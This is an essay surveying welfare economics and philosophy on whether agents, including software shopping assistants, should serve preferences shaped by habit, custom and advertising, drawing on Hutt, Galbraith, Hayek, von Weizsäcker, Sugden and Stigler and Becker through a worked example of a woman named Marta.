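# Whether preferences formed by habit and custom should guide those who act for us

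## What it means to serve a preference that habit or custom has formed

Officials, guardians, financial advisers and software assistants all make choices on behalf of other people, usually guided by what those people want. Welfare economists, who judge policies and institutions by their effect on people's lives, mostly do the same. They consider a policy good when it gives people more of what they prefer. This approach is easiest to defend when people's wants are their own and don't change. But people also want things because they are used to them, because their neighbours expect it, because they have come to value money for its own sake, or because the things are new. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether someone who acts for a person should be guided by such wants.

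Suppose Marta has an assistant, human or software, that shops and plans for her. She has bought the same coffee for fifteen years, gives the wedding presents her community expects, saves far more money than she has plans for, and replaces her phone every year. An assistant that continues these patterns will reorder the coffee, send the presents, move the surplus into savings, and order the next phone. Which of these wants should the assistant serve?

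### Preference, welfare and consumer sovereignty

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. She may show it in a choice, state it, or hold it on reflection, and these can differ. Marta, for example, may keep saving even though she says she ought to spend more. Economists work mostly with revealed preference, which an observer infers from what a person chose when other options were available. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs 2016), a survey of how economists explain unstable preferences, sets out what this inference assumes. A choice gives no evidence about options that were not on offer. The observer also has to assume that the chooser saw everything relevant about the options and, when combining several choices, that their settings made no difference. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who would never take the biggest slice of cake but is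 happy when someone forces it on her. An observer who saw only her own choice would wrongly conclude that she likes small slices. An observer could make the same mistake about Marta's wedding presents.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Satisfying someone's preferences may fail to improve their welfare for at least two reasons. Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

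Consumer sovereignty is the principle that an economic arrangement should be judged by how well it serves what consumers themselves want. The name comes from the economist William Harold Hutt and is usually traced to his book *Economists and the Public* (1936), although he believed he had first used it in print in an article of March 1934. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, describes it as an ideal for assessing different economic systems and as Hutt's reworking of John Stuart Mill's idea of individual sovereignty. Hutt wrote less about welfare than later users of his phrase did. According to Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, he gave only passing attention to maximising it and focused on why consumers should hold so much power in a free society. The phrase has since meant both that consumers should do well by their own standards and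 that they should be in charge.

Jerome Rothenberg's encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* distinguishes consumer sovereignty from two other principles that people often confuse with it. One is freedom of choice, the principle that people should make and carry out the decisions that affect their own welfare. A planning authority could respect consumer sovereignty without freedom of choice by finding out what people want through questionnaires, votes or psychological tests and then producing exactly that. It could also allow freedom of choice without consumer sovereignty by deciding by itself what to produce and letting people buy the output freely at prices at which everything sells.

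Pareto optimality, the other related idea, is a rule for comparing whole social outcomes, under which one outcome is better than another only if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Consumer sovereignty includes no such rule. Suppose a change makes 100 million people much better off and one person slightly worse off. A strict follower of the Pareto rule cannot call that an improvement, but a believer in consumer sovereignty can, given some further principle for weighing gains against losses.

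The difference between sovereignty and freedom of choice matters when Marta's assistant acts for her. Rothenberg gives the example of a patient who lets a doctor make every important decision about treatment. The patient seems to give up sovereignty, but has in effect appointed the doctor to decide in the patient's interest. He contrasts this with a television viewer who freely picks what to watch and believes that this shapes the programmes, while the sponsor responds to sales of its product. Marta is in the patient's position if her assistant works for her, but she may be closer to the viewer if the shops pay the assistant.

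### When the measuring rod changes length

Consumer sovereignty requires preferences that do not depend on the arrangement being judged. Endogenous preferences fail this requirement because the consumption, institutions or policies that an economist uses them to judge also change them. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table. He had used the same image in his 2001 Thünen lecture, *Welfare Economics bei endogenen Präferenzen*.

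Suppose Marta would rank coffee A above coffee B after some months of drinking A, but B above A after some months of drinking B. She now drinks A, and her assistant considers whether switching her to B would be an improvement. The switch would be a loss by her current tastes but a gain by the tastes she would have afterwards. She need not be confused or badly informed at either time. Keeping her on A doesn't avoid the problem, because another year of A also shapes her tastes. Von Weizsäcker considers the advice to stay with whatever one currently has, and remarks that it would fit poorly with a discipline that has always favored reform.

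He thinks this difficulty explains why economists assumed for so long that preferences are fixed, since they saw no other way to judge an economy by the preferences of individuals alone. George Stigler and Gary Becker made the best-known defence of the assumption in 1977. In their account, a household wants the enjoyment it produces by combining coffee, time and acquired skill, rather than the coffee itself. Years of drinking coffee build up the skill. Marta would then like what she always liked but have become better at getting it from this brand, so her preferences could still serve as a fixed measure.

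Jacobs reports two objections. Tyler Cowen doubted that there is much difference between saying that listening to music changes how well it relaxes the listener and saying that it changes her taste for music. Joel Sobel complained that whoever builds the model can choose the skills and their effects freely, so hardly any behaviour could refute it. Treating a change in taste as a change in skill would at least give the assistant one standard, Marta's enjoyment over her whole life. But the assistant could hardly tell from her purchases how much skill she would acquire at enjoying a coffee she has never drunk.

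The problem is worse when someone else can change a person's tastes. Rothenberg asks whether advertising helps people get what they already want or changes what they want. If wants are trivial and easy to manipulate, he argues, there is little reason to design production to satisfy them precisely, and it might be more efficient to make whatever is cheap and persuade people that they want it. John Harsanyi came close to this view in 1954. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, he wrote that part of a community's economic problem is how to divide its resources between satisfying people's present tastes and educating them into others. Jacobs calls this attitude relaxed and probably naive, but it is hard to see how an assistant whose purchases shape Marta's tastes could avoid some version of the choice.

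### Habit, custom and two meanings of "adaptive"

Psychologists and economists use the word "habit" for different things. In psychology a habit is a learned response that a familiar setting sets off and that can run without a present goal: Marta's hand goes to the usual bag while she is thinking about the bus. In economics, habit formation is a pattern in demand, in which past consumption of a good raises present demand for it. The usual model makes a person's utility at time *t* depend on present consumption *xₜ* and on a "habit stock" *hₜ*, a discounted sum of what she consumed before:

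*hₜ = βxₜ₋₁ + β²xₜ₋₂ + …*, with *β* between 0 and 1.

In one version, only the difference between present consumption and the stock counts. If *β* is one half, someone who has long drunk one cup a day has a stock of about one, and someone who has long drunk three has a stock of about three. If each drinks two cups today, the light drinker has about one cup more than she is used to, while the heavy drinker has about one cup less.

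A person could think carefully about every cup of coffee and still fit this model's equation, so statistical evidence of habit formation does not show whether Marta reaches for her coffee automatically. Hendrik Houthakker and Lester Taylor found such evidence for most of the American commodities they examined in 1966, but some later studies of households did not find it.

A custom is a practice that people follow partly because others follow it or expect it of them. Giving wedding presents is an example. It need not be a habit in the psychologist's sense, since Marta may think hard about each present.

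"Adaptive preferences" is an even more misleading term, because its two main uses have opposite implications. Von Weizsäcker uses it for a condition on how tastes change: if a person prefers a change before making it, she still prefers it once her tastes have adjusted. Someone who lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris will, after moving, still rather live in Paris. A person who always wants whatever she does not have would violate the condition. Von Weizsäcker sees it as good news when people meet the condition, because he argues that welfare economics can then still apply when tastes change. He also calls the condition "preference conservatism", the term used from here on.

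The philosopher Jon Elster used "adaptive preference" for something less welcome, a preference that a person has lowered or redirected to fit what she can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. From here on, the term has only Elster's sense. Marta's preference for her coffee could fit both descriptions. Perhaps it was the only coffee the village shop stocked when she was poor, and she talked herself out of wanting any other. Her preference would then be adaptive, but we still wouldn't know whether a change she now favoured would go on pleasing her after she had made it.

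### Evidence, part of welfare, or authority

An agent, meaning any person, institution or software that decides or acts for someone else, can have three different reasons to take a preference seriously.

A preference formed by habit or custom may be evidence of what is good for the person who holds it. Marta knows her own life better than her assistant does, so her rankings are some evidence of what would benefit her, though they are less reliable when she is poorly placed to judge. Rothenberg lists the conditions under which buyers can look after themselves: adequate information is easy to get, competition soon drives out inferior brands, and an occasional mistake does little harm. Buying coffee meets these conditions fairly well, but buying a house or agreeing to a dangerous operation does not.

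Satisfying a preference may also be part of what is good for the person. If so, Marta's life goes better, at least a little, because she gets what she wants or is attached to, and how she came to want it matters much less. Economists who equate welfare with the satisfaction of preferences hold the strongest version of this view. Hausman and McPherson deny that the two are the same, but one can agree with them and still think that getting what one cares about is one good among others.

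The preference may instead have authority, meaning that the person has a claim on the agent to comply with it, whether or not complying would be good for the person. Von Weizsäcker compares this to a ballot, which is valid whatever reasons or causes led the voter to cast it. He wants similar protection for the other decisions that free people make within their rights, an imaginary "decision box" that shields them from outside pressure. He is writing about what citizens and governments may do to one another. Marta, however, has hired her assistant and handed over some decisions, so the authority of her wants depends partly on her instructions, which may have been vague.

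The coffee habit does very differently in these roles. As evidence it is weak. If Marta buys a bag a month, fifteen years of purchases look like 180 votes for the brand. But if she compared coffees once, in the first year, and has picked up the same bag ever since, they come to a single comparison that is fifteen years old. She has never ranked the coffees that reached the shops later, and the roaster may have changed the beans. (How far repeated choices really lose contact with a person's goals is a matter for experiment.)

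The same habit may be an important part of Marta's welfare. The familiar taste is a regular part of her morning, and a coffee she would have liked just as well fifteen years ago now tastes wrong to her. The repetition that made her preference unreliable as evidence also created her attachment to the coffee. In the economists' model, however, a larger habit stock lowers the utility a person gets from a given amount, so Marta might suffer if the coffee disappeared and yet enjoy it no more than a newcomer does.

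The authority of a habitual preference depends on what the person has asked for. Suppose Marta always buys the same brand of coffee. If she wrote the brand on the shopping list, an assistant that quietly substitutes a better one has overstepped, however much she enjoys it. If she asked it only to keep the kitchen stocked, her habit has much less authority over what it buys. If she ranks her usual coffee last in a blind tasting of five, that is evidence against the brand, but she can still ask for it, and her instruction has as much authority as before. If she tells the assistant to surprise her, she has waived her claim to the usual brand, though she may still miss its taste.

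Five views about what the assistant should do have serious defenders. Some hold that a person's choice counts whatever formed it, so the assistant should buy what Marta chooses. Von Weizsäcker argues that changing tastes can still rank outcomes, provided they change in the conservative way he describes. Others would have the assistant serve only corrected preferences, the ones Marta would have with full information, careful reasoning and no distorting influence. Elster and those who follow him hold that the wrong kind of origin can disqualify a want. Still others would judge Marta's welfare by how her life feels to her, or by her capabilities (what she is really able to do and be), without relying on her preferences.

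## The view that a person's choice counts whatever formed it

On the simplest of the five views, how a person came to want something does not matter. If Marta chooses a coffee, a present or a phone, her choice counts the same whether it came from long thought, fifteen years of repetition, her neighbours' example or an advertisement. Supporters hold that the origin of her want gives nobody else a reason to set it aside, and they can hold this without believing that she chooses well. Around 1960, two economists argued about one kind of origin that does seem to give others a reason to set a want aside.

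### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that production creates

John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist at Harvard, thought that rich countries cared too much about producing more. The usual case for higher output was that people still had urgent wants. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, replied that as a society grows richer, production increasingly creates the wants that it then satisfies. This can happen passively, when one household's purchase makes the neighbours want the same thing, or actively, through advertising and salesmanship. His argument runs as follows:

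1. The case for producing more consumer goods rests on the urgency of the wants they would satisfy.
2. In a rich society, the production of goods creates many of these wants.
3. Nobody can defend a process by pointing to wants that the process itself creates.
4. So these wants give no reason to produce more.

Economists could therefore no longer assume, he concluded, that welfare is higher when production is higher. It might be the same.

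Galbraith defends the third premise with a story about a man attacked every morning by demons, who give him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. If the demons come through no doing of his own, it makes sense for him to find the shirts. But if he raised the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stir them up, he might wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith accepts that a society could have an admirable case for satisfying wants of bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origin. He objects only when a want is caused by the same activity it is supposed to justify.

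He also claimed more broadly that a want can be urgent only if it originates with the person. He argued that nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he needs food, so if advertisers can create a want, it can't be very pressing. This claim is easier to attack, because someone with an undiagnosed illness may not want a medicine until she hears of it, and then want it urgently.

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist and defender of free markets, went after the broader claim in 1961. His article, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, is among the essays in DiLorenzo's collection *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). Hayek agreed that people would not want most things if they didn't live among others who provide them. Only the wants for food, shelter and sex are probably innate, he thought. He then argued:

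1. People learn nearly all their other wants from what others make and enjoy.
2. If a want were unimportant because production gave rise to it, the wants for literature, music and painting would be unimportant.
3. Those wants are not unimportant.
4. So a want can depend on production and still be important.

People did not want novels until novels existed, but Hayek did not think this made his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope less important. He also saw nothing wrong with schools deliberately creating a taste for poetry in children.

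This refutes the claim that urgent wants must be original, but it is a weaker objection to the story about the demons. Someone who learns to enjoy Austen has feelings she would otherwise never have had, so she gains from acquiring the want and satisfying it. Other wants leave a person no better off than before, even once they are satisfied. Suppose Marta is content with her phone, at 10 on some scale of satisfaction. An advertisement makes the phone seem old, and her satisfaction drops to 7. She buys the new model and returns to 10. She seems to gain three points when she buys it, but over the whole episode her satisfaction hasn't risen and she has paid for a phone. If the new phone had taken her to 14, the advertiser would have done for her roughly what a good teacher does. The seller makes the same profit in both cases, so the profit doesn't show whether she is better off.

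Hayek also doubted that sellers have much power over wants. He accused Galbraith of blurring the difference between production influencing what people want and particular producers deciding what particular consumers will want. Producers compete, he argued, and each consumer still chooses among their offers. Even if only one producer put pressure on a person, he thought, the example of other people would soon outweigh it. But Hayek admitted that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers could determine wants. His defence therefore depends on how well persuasion works and how much competition limits it. In a later edition, Galbraith put American advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion, which suggests that sellers expect advertising to work but doesn't show how well it does. Competition among phone makers may not protect Marta, since all of them profit if she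 comes to think of a one-year-old phone as old.

So when a seller profits from a want it created, the sale doesn't show that the buyer is better off than if the seller had left her alone. Hayek's reply leaves this narrow but serious doubt unanswered.

That doubt gives nobody the right to decide for her. Hayek's main fear was political, because he thought Galbraith's argument served to justify forcing people to spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of. He could fear this without believing that tastes are fixed. Dold and Lewis (2022), in *F.A. Hayek on the political economy of endogenous preferences*, find that changing preferences play a significant role in several parts of his work, although he also said that economists should take preferences as given. One can accept everything Galbraith says about advertising and still deny that an official should choose Marta's phone.

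### Why a ballot counts whatever caused the vote

Von Weizsäcker compares free choices to ballots without denying that they have causes. An economist may study why a person votes or shops as she does, and may predict her choices quite well. But in his view, anyone asking whether her choice should stand has to leave those facts out. He describes his "decision box" as a kind of filter on the facts that a theorist of a free society may use.

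A good reason for such a filter is that every choice has causes. If an official could discount a vote by showing that upbringing or habit produced it, he could discount any vote, and he would probably start with the ones he disliked. The same is true of Marta's purchases. Perhaps she learned thrift from her parents and her taste in coffee from the village shop, but the person who wants to correct her also learned his opinions somewhere. Under a rule that ignores causes, no one can use them as an excuse to interfere.

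The rule does not make every influence acceptable. People vote in secret so that nobody can pressure them, and democracies generally forbid buying votes. These protections deal with bad influences in advance and for everyone, so officials counting the votes don't have to guess which voters gave in. A government could treat shopping the same way, by punishing deceptive advertising and otherwise letting purchases stand. Supporters of this view can therefore take Galbraith's worry seriously, as long as the remedy restricts what sellers do and leaves buyers to choose.

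Hutt had already compared the market to the ballot box, but to show how consumers direct production. Fellner and Spash (2014), in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, object that citizens have one vote each, while the richest consumers have millions of votes for every one that the poorest have. Shoppers also don't need majority agreement to get what they want. Hutt saw the problem of inequality, and called for public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes to make consumers more equal. Fellner and Spash's objection is a good one against the claim that markets are democratic, but it doesn't refute the point of von Weizsäcker's comparison, that the cause of a choice doesn't affect its validity.

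Hutt also held this view early on, and he did not idealize consumers. Fellner and Spash report that he thought people acquire their tastes from outside, or have them imposed, and act largely from habit. He doubted that they know their own best interests. He defended consumers' sovereignty anyway, because he valued a tolerant, peaceful society.

### Respecting choices or maximising utility

The German economist Viktor Vanberg has turned this attitude into a general principle. In *Two kinds of political economy*, Vanberg (2025) contrasts utility individualism, which he finds in welfare economics, with choice individualism, which he finds in the work of James Buchanan, an American economist who studied how people might agree on the rules they live under. A utility individualist measures how well each outcome satisfies people and recommends the one that does best. In Vanberg's view, this treats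 people as sources of measurements, and once the economist has the measurements, nobody needs to ask them anything. A choice individualist looks at what people have actually chosen or agreed to, provided they did so voluntarily and with adequate information.

If Marta's assistant is a utility individualist and expects her to enjoy coffee B more, it will buy B. If it is a choice individualist, it will tell her about B and buy the coffee she picks. The utility individualist may do more for her welfare if it is right about the coffee. Vanberg accepts that advisers sometimes know better than a person what is good for her. He thinks this gives them a reason to inform her, but no authority to override her.

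Changing tastes are a smaller problem for a choice individualist. Marta can choose only with the tastes she has now, and an assistant that follows her choice needs no fixed scale to compare her life as a drinker of A with her life as a drinker of B. But the assistant can't tell whether a switch made her life better.

Buchanan also cared about choice rather than preference because he worried that making preference the basic idea might justify social planning, as the British economist Robert Sugden reports in an essay on Buchanan's 1964 paper "What Should Economists Do?". If only the satisfaction of preferences matters, a planner like Rothenberg's planning authority, which works from questionnaires, could do everything that matters without letting anyone choose.

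### Opportunity without consistent preferences

Sugden's own proposal does not assume that people have consistent preferences. Behavioural economists find that choices often change with details that should make no difference. Suppose Marta picks tea when tea comes first on the list and coffee when coffee comes first. She has no settled ranking of the two for an assistant to satisfy. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), Sugden restates consumer sovereignty without requiring such a ranking. He explains in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a later reply to a critic, that what matters is each person's opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences she wants to act on at the time of each choice.

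If Marta can choose between tea and coffee, and a change lets her choose cocoa as well, she has more opportunity. An observer can say this without knowing what she would pick, or whether she would pick the same thing tomorrow. In a paper on competitive markets, Sugden therefore assesses people's sets of options by a criterion that does not refer to preferences. In *“The Community of Advantage” by Robert Sugden*, a review of Sugden's 2018 book, Godden quotes the book's central assumption that each citizen will regard more opportunity for herself as better than less.

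The 2004 article models an economy in which rational traders compete for profit by dealing with consumers who need not be rational. In equilibrium, this economy satisfies the criterion, roughly because if a consumer wanted something and would pay what it cost to supply, some trader could profit by offering it. The trader doesn't need to know why she wants it, and she may have bad reasons or none. The result should surprise anyone who thought that the case for markets depends on rational consumers. It does not answer Galbraith, though, because the economy would satisfy the criterion even if the trader had created the want.

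A person with unstable preferences may use her options in ways she would now regret. Sugden argues that she can still have reason to care about having those options, because she can regard her future wants as her own, even if she can't predict them and would now like them to be different. Marta may intend to stop replacing her phone every year. If she wants a new one next spring, she can still see that as her own decision. Sugden calls a person with this attitude a responsible agent, and says she delegates future decisions to her future self. He has since wondered whether he was wrong to present this ideal so uncritically.

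### Choosers who are still in the making

Herbert Gintis, an American economist, objected in papers of 1972 and 1974 that institutions shape the people who choose as well as the options they choose from. Suppose schools teach children to value high pay and put up with dull work, and as adults they freely choose dull, well-paid jobs. Their choices would be poor evidence in favour of those schools, since different schools would have produced adults who chose differently. In 1993, Gintis and Samuel Bowles argued that if other starting conditions would have given people other wants, it is hard to avoid asking why the present wants should be the ones to satisfy. *Stability of the liberal order moral learning and constitutional choice* (2021) criticises Buchanan on related grounds, for writing about how individuals make themselves into the people they want to be while paying too little attention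 to the institutions and relationships that structure this process.

A defender can reply that Gintis's objection concerns the justification of institutions, and that an agent who follows a person's choice need not be justifying anything. When Marta's assistant buys the coffee she asked for, it does not have to claim that her society formed her tastes well. Anyone who overruled her would have been through the same sort of schools. I think this reply succeeds for the assistant, but it is no help to an official who has to choose between two school systems when the graduates of each would prefer their own. Asking everyone to agree on the rules, as Buchanan proposed, doesn't solve the official's problem either, because the existing rules have already influenced the people who would have to agree. (Von Weizsäcker's formal result is an attempt to get around this difficulty.)

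Schubert (2015), in the article Sugden was replying to, also called *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, raised a different problem. People are still finding out what they like, and while they do so they sometimes want to restrict their own future choices. He thought they want these constraints partly to protect themselves from passing emotions and from having too many options. He proposed judging institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences, rather than satisfy the ones they already have.

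Sugden answers with a choice between two shops. One is a supermarket with everything a shopper normally buys and plenty of other things to try. The other sells only a few exotic products that she has never tasted. Hardly anyone would do the weekly shopping in the second, so, he argues, learning new preferences can't be what people want most. He also thinks that Schubert exaggerates the harm of having many options. In a well-known experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that shoppers were less likely to buy jam when a tasting booth offered 24 kinds than when it offered six, but Sugden says that later research has not replicated the result. He concedes that some people want outside constraints, for example against addictive products. A market serves them badly, because they can buy a way out of a constraint as easily as the constraint itself. He regards such cases as exceptional.

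The supermarket example works well against replacing opportunity with opportunity to learn, but less well against caring about both. A supermarket shopper at least walks past unfamiliar products. If Marta's assistant does the shopping and reorders what she bought last time, she could still ask for any of those products, but she may never find out that they exist.

Other critics think Sugden leaves out too much psychology. *Taking psychology seriously* calls his criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. The paper draws on self-determination theory, an account of human motivation that gives autonomy a central place. The economist Malte Dold argues that information and a wide range of options are not enough to make a choice autonomous, because people also need the ability to reflect on their wants and on the influences around them.

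He relies partly on a 2013 experiment in which Halpern and colleagues asked terminally ill patients to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. When the form had the comfort box ticked in advance, 77 percent chose comfort, compared with 66 percent when no box was ticked and 43 percent when the life-extension box was ticked. The researchers then told the patients about the ticked boxes, explained that they had assigned the forms at random, and let them change their choices. Only two of the 132 patients did.

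Dold takes this to show that a default can go on influencing people even after they know about it. That is awkward for Vanberg, who relies on information to make choices count. The gap of 34 percentage points between the two pre-ticked forms suggests that the form decided the answer for about a third of the patients. But the last step of the experiment is hard to interpret. Patients who kept their answers may still have been influenced by the form, may have thought about their answers and found them acceptable, or may have had no strong preference to begin with.

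The best answer to Dold is that if a choice counted only when the person was capable enough, somebody would have to judge her capability, and would then have exactly the power that the ballot comparison was meant to deny. It would be safer to improve the conditions in advance, with neutral forms, practice in making decisions and time to think, and then to accept what people choose. Dold's own proposal is mostly along these lines. He wants economists to care about the process of choosing as well as the options, and *Towards a Liberal Behavioural Political Economy* (Dold and Lewis, 2024) develops the idea under the name "capable agency". However, a neutral form is not always available, because someone has to decide, for example, which coffee comes first on the list.

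### Acting with an instruction and without one

If Marta tells her assistant to order the new phone, it can mention that her old one works perfectly well and that she saw three advertisements for the new one last week. On this view, if she still wants the new phone, the assistant should order it. Sugden compares the consumer to a real sovereign, who expresses her will for her subjects to obey rather than reporting a preference for an observer to weigh. The assistant doesn't have to work out how Marta came to want the phone, which it would probably do badly.

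The view gives much less guidance if Marta says nothing. Suppose she is travelling and can't be reached, and the kitchen has run out of coffee. Each of her earlier purchases was a choice to buy a particular bag on a particular day, so none of them was a choice about this month's coffee. The assistant may predict with great confidence that she would pick the usual brand, but she hasn't picked it. An assistant that acts on this prediction is serving a preference it has attributed to her, which is what Vanberg's utility individualist does.

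By Sugden's criterion, the assistant should avoid closing off options, so it should buy a small bag rather than a year's supply and leave Marta free to return what she doesn't want. But the criterion doesn't determine which small bag to buy. Adding an option to a set makes it larger, but neither of the sets {coffee A} and {coffee B} contains the other. Sugden's account of responsibility doesn't help much either, because his responsible agent leaves decisions to her own future self, while Marta has left this one to somebody else.

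She could have avoided the problem with a standing instruction, such as "keep buying the same coffee until I tell you to stop". The assistant would then follow her habit because she had told it to. But nobody can write such instructions for everything, and an assistant that asked her about every purchase would be of little use. When it has neither an instruction nor a chance to ask, it needs some other reason to prefer one coffee to another, such as a judgment about which would be better for her.

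## The view that changing tastes can still rank outcomes

An assistant without instructions needs some reason to prefer one option, and so does an official choosing between two school systems whose graduates each prefer the one they attended. A ranking that stayed fixed while tastes changed would help both. Economists have looked for such a ranking in fixed tastes beneath the changing ones, in what people buy once their habits have settled, and in the changes people would accept one after another.

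### Fixed tastes beneath the changing ones

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. They admitted that nobody could prove this directly, and defended it as a useful working rule. An economist who assumes fixed tastes has to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including implicit prices, to explain a change in behaviour, rather than attributing it to taste and looking no further.

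Their main example is good music, which people tend to want more of the more they hear. As with Marta's coffee, the explanation is acquired skill. Earlier listening and education build up "music capital", which lets a listener get more appreciation from each hour. Suppose an hour of Marta's time is worth €20. As a novice she gets two units of appreciation from an hour of listening, so each unit costs her €10. With experience she gets four, so each costs €5. She now consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, not because she likes it more. Her listening time can rise or fall as a result. If she wants three times as much appreciation, her hours rise by half, but if she wants only 50% more, they fall by a quarter.

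Heroin works the other way round, because using it reduces the user's capacity to get euphoria from it. Suppose a dose that used to give ten units of euphoria now gives five. A user who settles for eight units now needs 1.6 doses. He gets less euphoria and uses more heroin, again with unchanged tastes. Stigler and Becker conclude that preventing him from using heroin would make him worse off, but this conclusion depends entirely on his having correctly foreseen these effects when he chose to use it.

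Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the idea into a full theory in their 1988 article "A Theory of Rational Addiction". In their model, past smoking can lower a smoker's overall satisfaction yet raise the satisfaction he gets from one more cigarette. He plans ahead, so news of a future tax makes him smoke less today, and a lasting price rise reduces his smoking more over several years than it does at first. The model can rank a whole life with smoking, including the later damage, against one without it. But if he started at sixteen with no idea what would follow, his smoking is poor evidence that it gave him the better life.

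Stigler and Becker explain much habit and custom as a way to save the time and effort of making decisions. Marta could look for the cheapest seller before every purchase, or look occasionally and keep going back to the seller she found. Suppose a search takes time worth *C*, the good costs *p*, and the price she pays rises by a fraction *δ* with each purchase after a search. She does best to make about √(2*C*/*δp*) purchases between searches. If a bag of coffee costs €10, a search takes €5 worth of her time and the price rises by 1 percent with each purchase, she should search every ten bags. Her loyalty to one shop would then be sensible. However, if she has bought 180 bags since she last compared prices, the formula would justify her habit only if a search took more than €1,000 worth of her time.

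The same reasoning may explain why young people abandon old customs faster than their parents do. The two generations may have the same tastes, but an older person has learned to live well in the old way and has fewer years left to benefit from learning a new one. This explanation fits customs that contain useful knowledge, such as which wedding presents a couple will need. It fits less well if Marta gives presents because her neighbours expect them, since better information would not free her from their expectations.

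Fashion seems to be the hardest case for fixed tastes, because people stop liking clothes they were happy with a year ago. Stigler and Becker answer that people consistently want social distinction, which different goods provide at different times. They treat advertising similarly, as a source of knowledge, "whether real or fancied", about what a good will do for its buyer. An advertisement may wrongly persuade Marta that a new phone will raise her standing. Her tastes haven't changed, but she may still gain nothing from the phone, so assuming fixed tastes does not resolve Galbraith's worry about wants that sellers create.

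A rise in Marta's purchases could mean growing skill or growing tolerance. Stigler and Becker suggest telling the two apart by how strongly purchases respond to price, since they expect a strong response for beneficial addictions and a weak one for harmful ones. Becker and Murphy's model weakens this test, because in it users of harmful goods may also respond strongly given enough time.

### What people buy once habits have settled

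In models he published in the 1970s, Robert Pollak, another American economist, let a person's past purchases change her tastes. She buys what suits her present tastes and ignores how her purchases will affect her later ones. If prices and income stay the same, her purchases may settle into a stable pattern. The settled purchases at each set of prices make up her long-run demand. In some of these models, a person with one fixed utility function would have the same long-run demand. An observer could recover that function from her long-run demand and take it for her real preferences, but Pollak doubted that it would measure her welfare.

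For example, suppose Marta spends €12 a week on coffee and tea, at €1 a cup. Her satisfaction is √((*c* − ½*c*₋₁)*t*), where *c* is this week's number of coffees, *c*₋₁ is last week's, and *t* is this week's number of teas. Coffee therefore adds to her satisfaction only beyond half of last week's amount. If she has six of each every week, her satisfaction is about 4.24. Given the tastes this habit produces, she can raise it to 4.5 by switching to 7.5 coffees and 4.5 teas. But the next week she is used to more coffee, and the best she can manage is about 4.13. If she keeps choosing this way, she ends up with eight coffees and four teas a week, and a satisfaction of 4.

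In the long run Marta behaves like someone who ranks baskets by *c*²*t*. That ranking puts eight coffees and four teas (256) above six of each (216). Yet she was more satisfied with six of each, if we can compare her satisfaction before and after the habit grew.

### Improvement by small steps

In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, an early statement of his theory, von Weizsäcker (2005) treats utility levels under different tastes as incomparable because they represent different preferences. He asks which changes a person would accept, one after another, if her tastes adjusted to each change before the next came. In an improving sequence, she prefers each basket of goods to the one before it, judging by the tastes that the earlier basket gave her.

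Suppose Marta goes to concerts and eats in restaurants. Write (2, 2) for a month with two concerts and two restaurant meals. Her satisfaction from *x*₁ concerts and *x*₂ meals is

*U* = −[*g*/*x*₁ + (1 − *g*)/*x*₂],

where *g* is the weight she gives to concerts and a figure closer to zero is better. Habit determines the weight: *g*/(1 − *g*) equals *w*, last month's ratio of concerts to meals. (The example follows the form of one in von Weizsäcker's 2013 draft, but restores an exponent that is missing from the draft's demand formula.)

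When Marta is used to (2, 2), she gets −0.50 from it and would get −0.68 from (9, 0.8), a month with nine concerts and, on average, four fifths of a restaurant meal. So she turns the change down. When she is used to (9, 0.8), she gets −0.20 from it and would get −0.50 from (2, 2), so she refuses to go back. If the assistant considered only these two options, it would have to leave her wherever she was. But she would accept the same change in four steps:

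| Concerts and meals a month | Old quantities divided by new ones, added up | *V* = √(*x*₁*x*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | – | 2.00 |
| (3, 1.6) | 0.67 + 1.25 = 1.92 | 2.19 |
| (4.5, 1.25) | 0.67 + 1.28 = 1.95 | 2.37 |
| (6.5, 1) | 0.69 + 1.25 = 1.94 | 2.55 |
| (9, 0.8) | 0.72 + 1.25 = 1.97 | 2.68 |

For each step, the middle column gives the old quantity of each good divided by the new quantity, added over both goods. Because of how habit sets her weights, Marta prefers a new basket to her usual one whenever this sum is less than 2. The sum is below 2 for all four steps, so she prefers the new basket each time. It is 2.72 for the direct jump from (2, 2) to (9, 0.8) and 4.9 for the jump back, so she would not prefer the new basket in either case.

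The same check shows that no series of improvements can take Marta back to (2, 2). The average of two positive numbers is never smaller than the square root of their product. If the two ratios add up to less than 2, their average is below 1, so their product is also below 1. The product of the new quantities is then larger than the product of the old ones, so *V* goes up. This holds for every improvement, whatever Marta is used to by then, so every later basket has a higher *V* than (2, 2).

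An observer could also recover *V* from Marta's long-run demand. Suppose she is used to equal numbers of concerts and meals, and a concert now costs twice as much as a meal. She first cuts back to 0.71 concerts per meal, then to 0.59, and eventually to 0.5, where she spends the same amount on each. Someone with fixed preferences given by *V* would move to 0.5 at once. Pollak distrusted functions of this kind, but von Weizsäcker gives *V* a meaning that doesn't require measuring satisfaction. One basket has a higher *V* than another if and only if an improving sequence leads from the second to the first.

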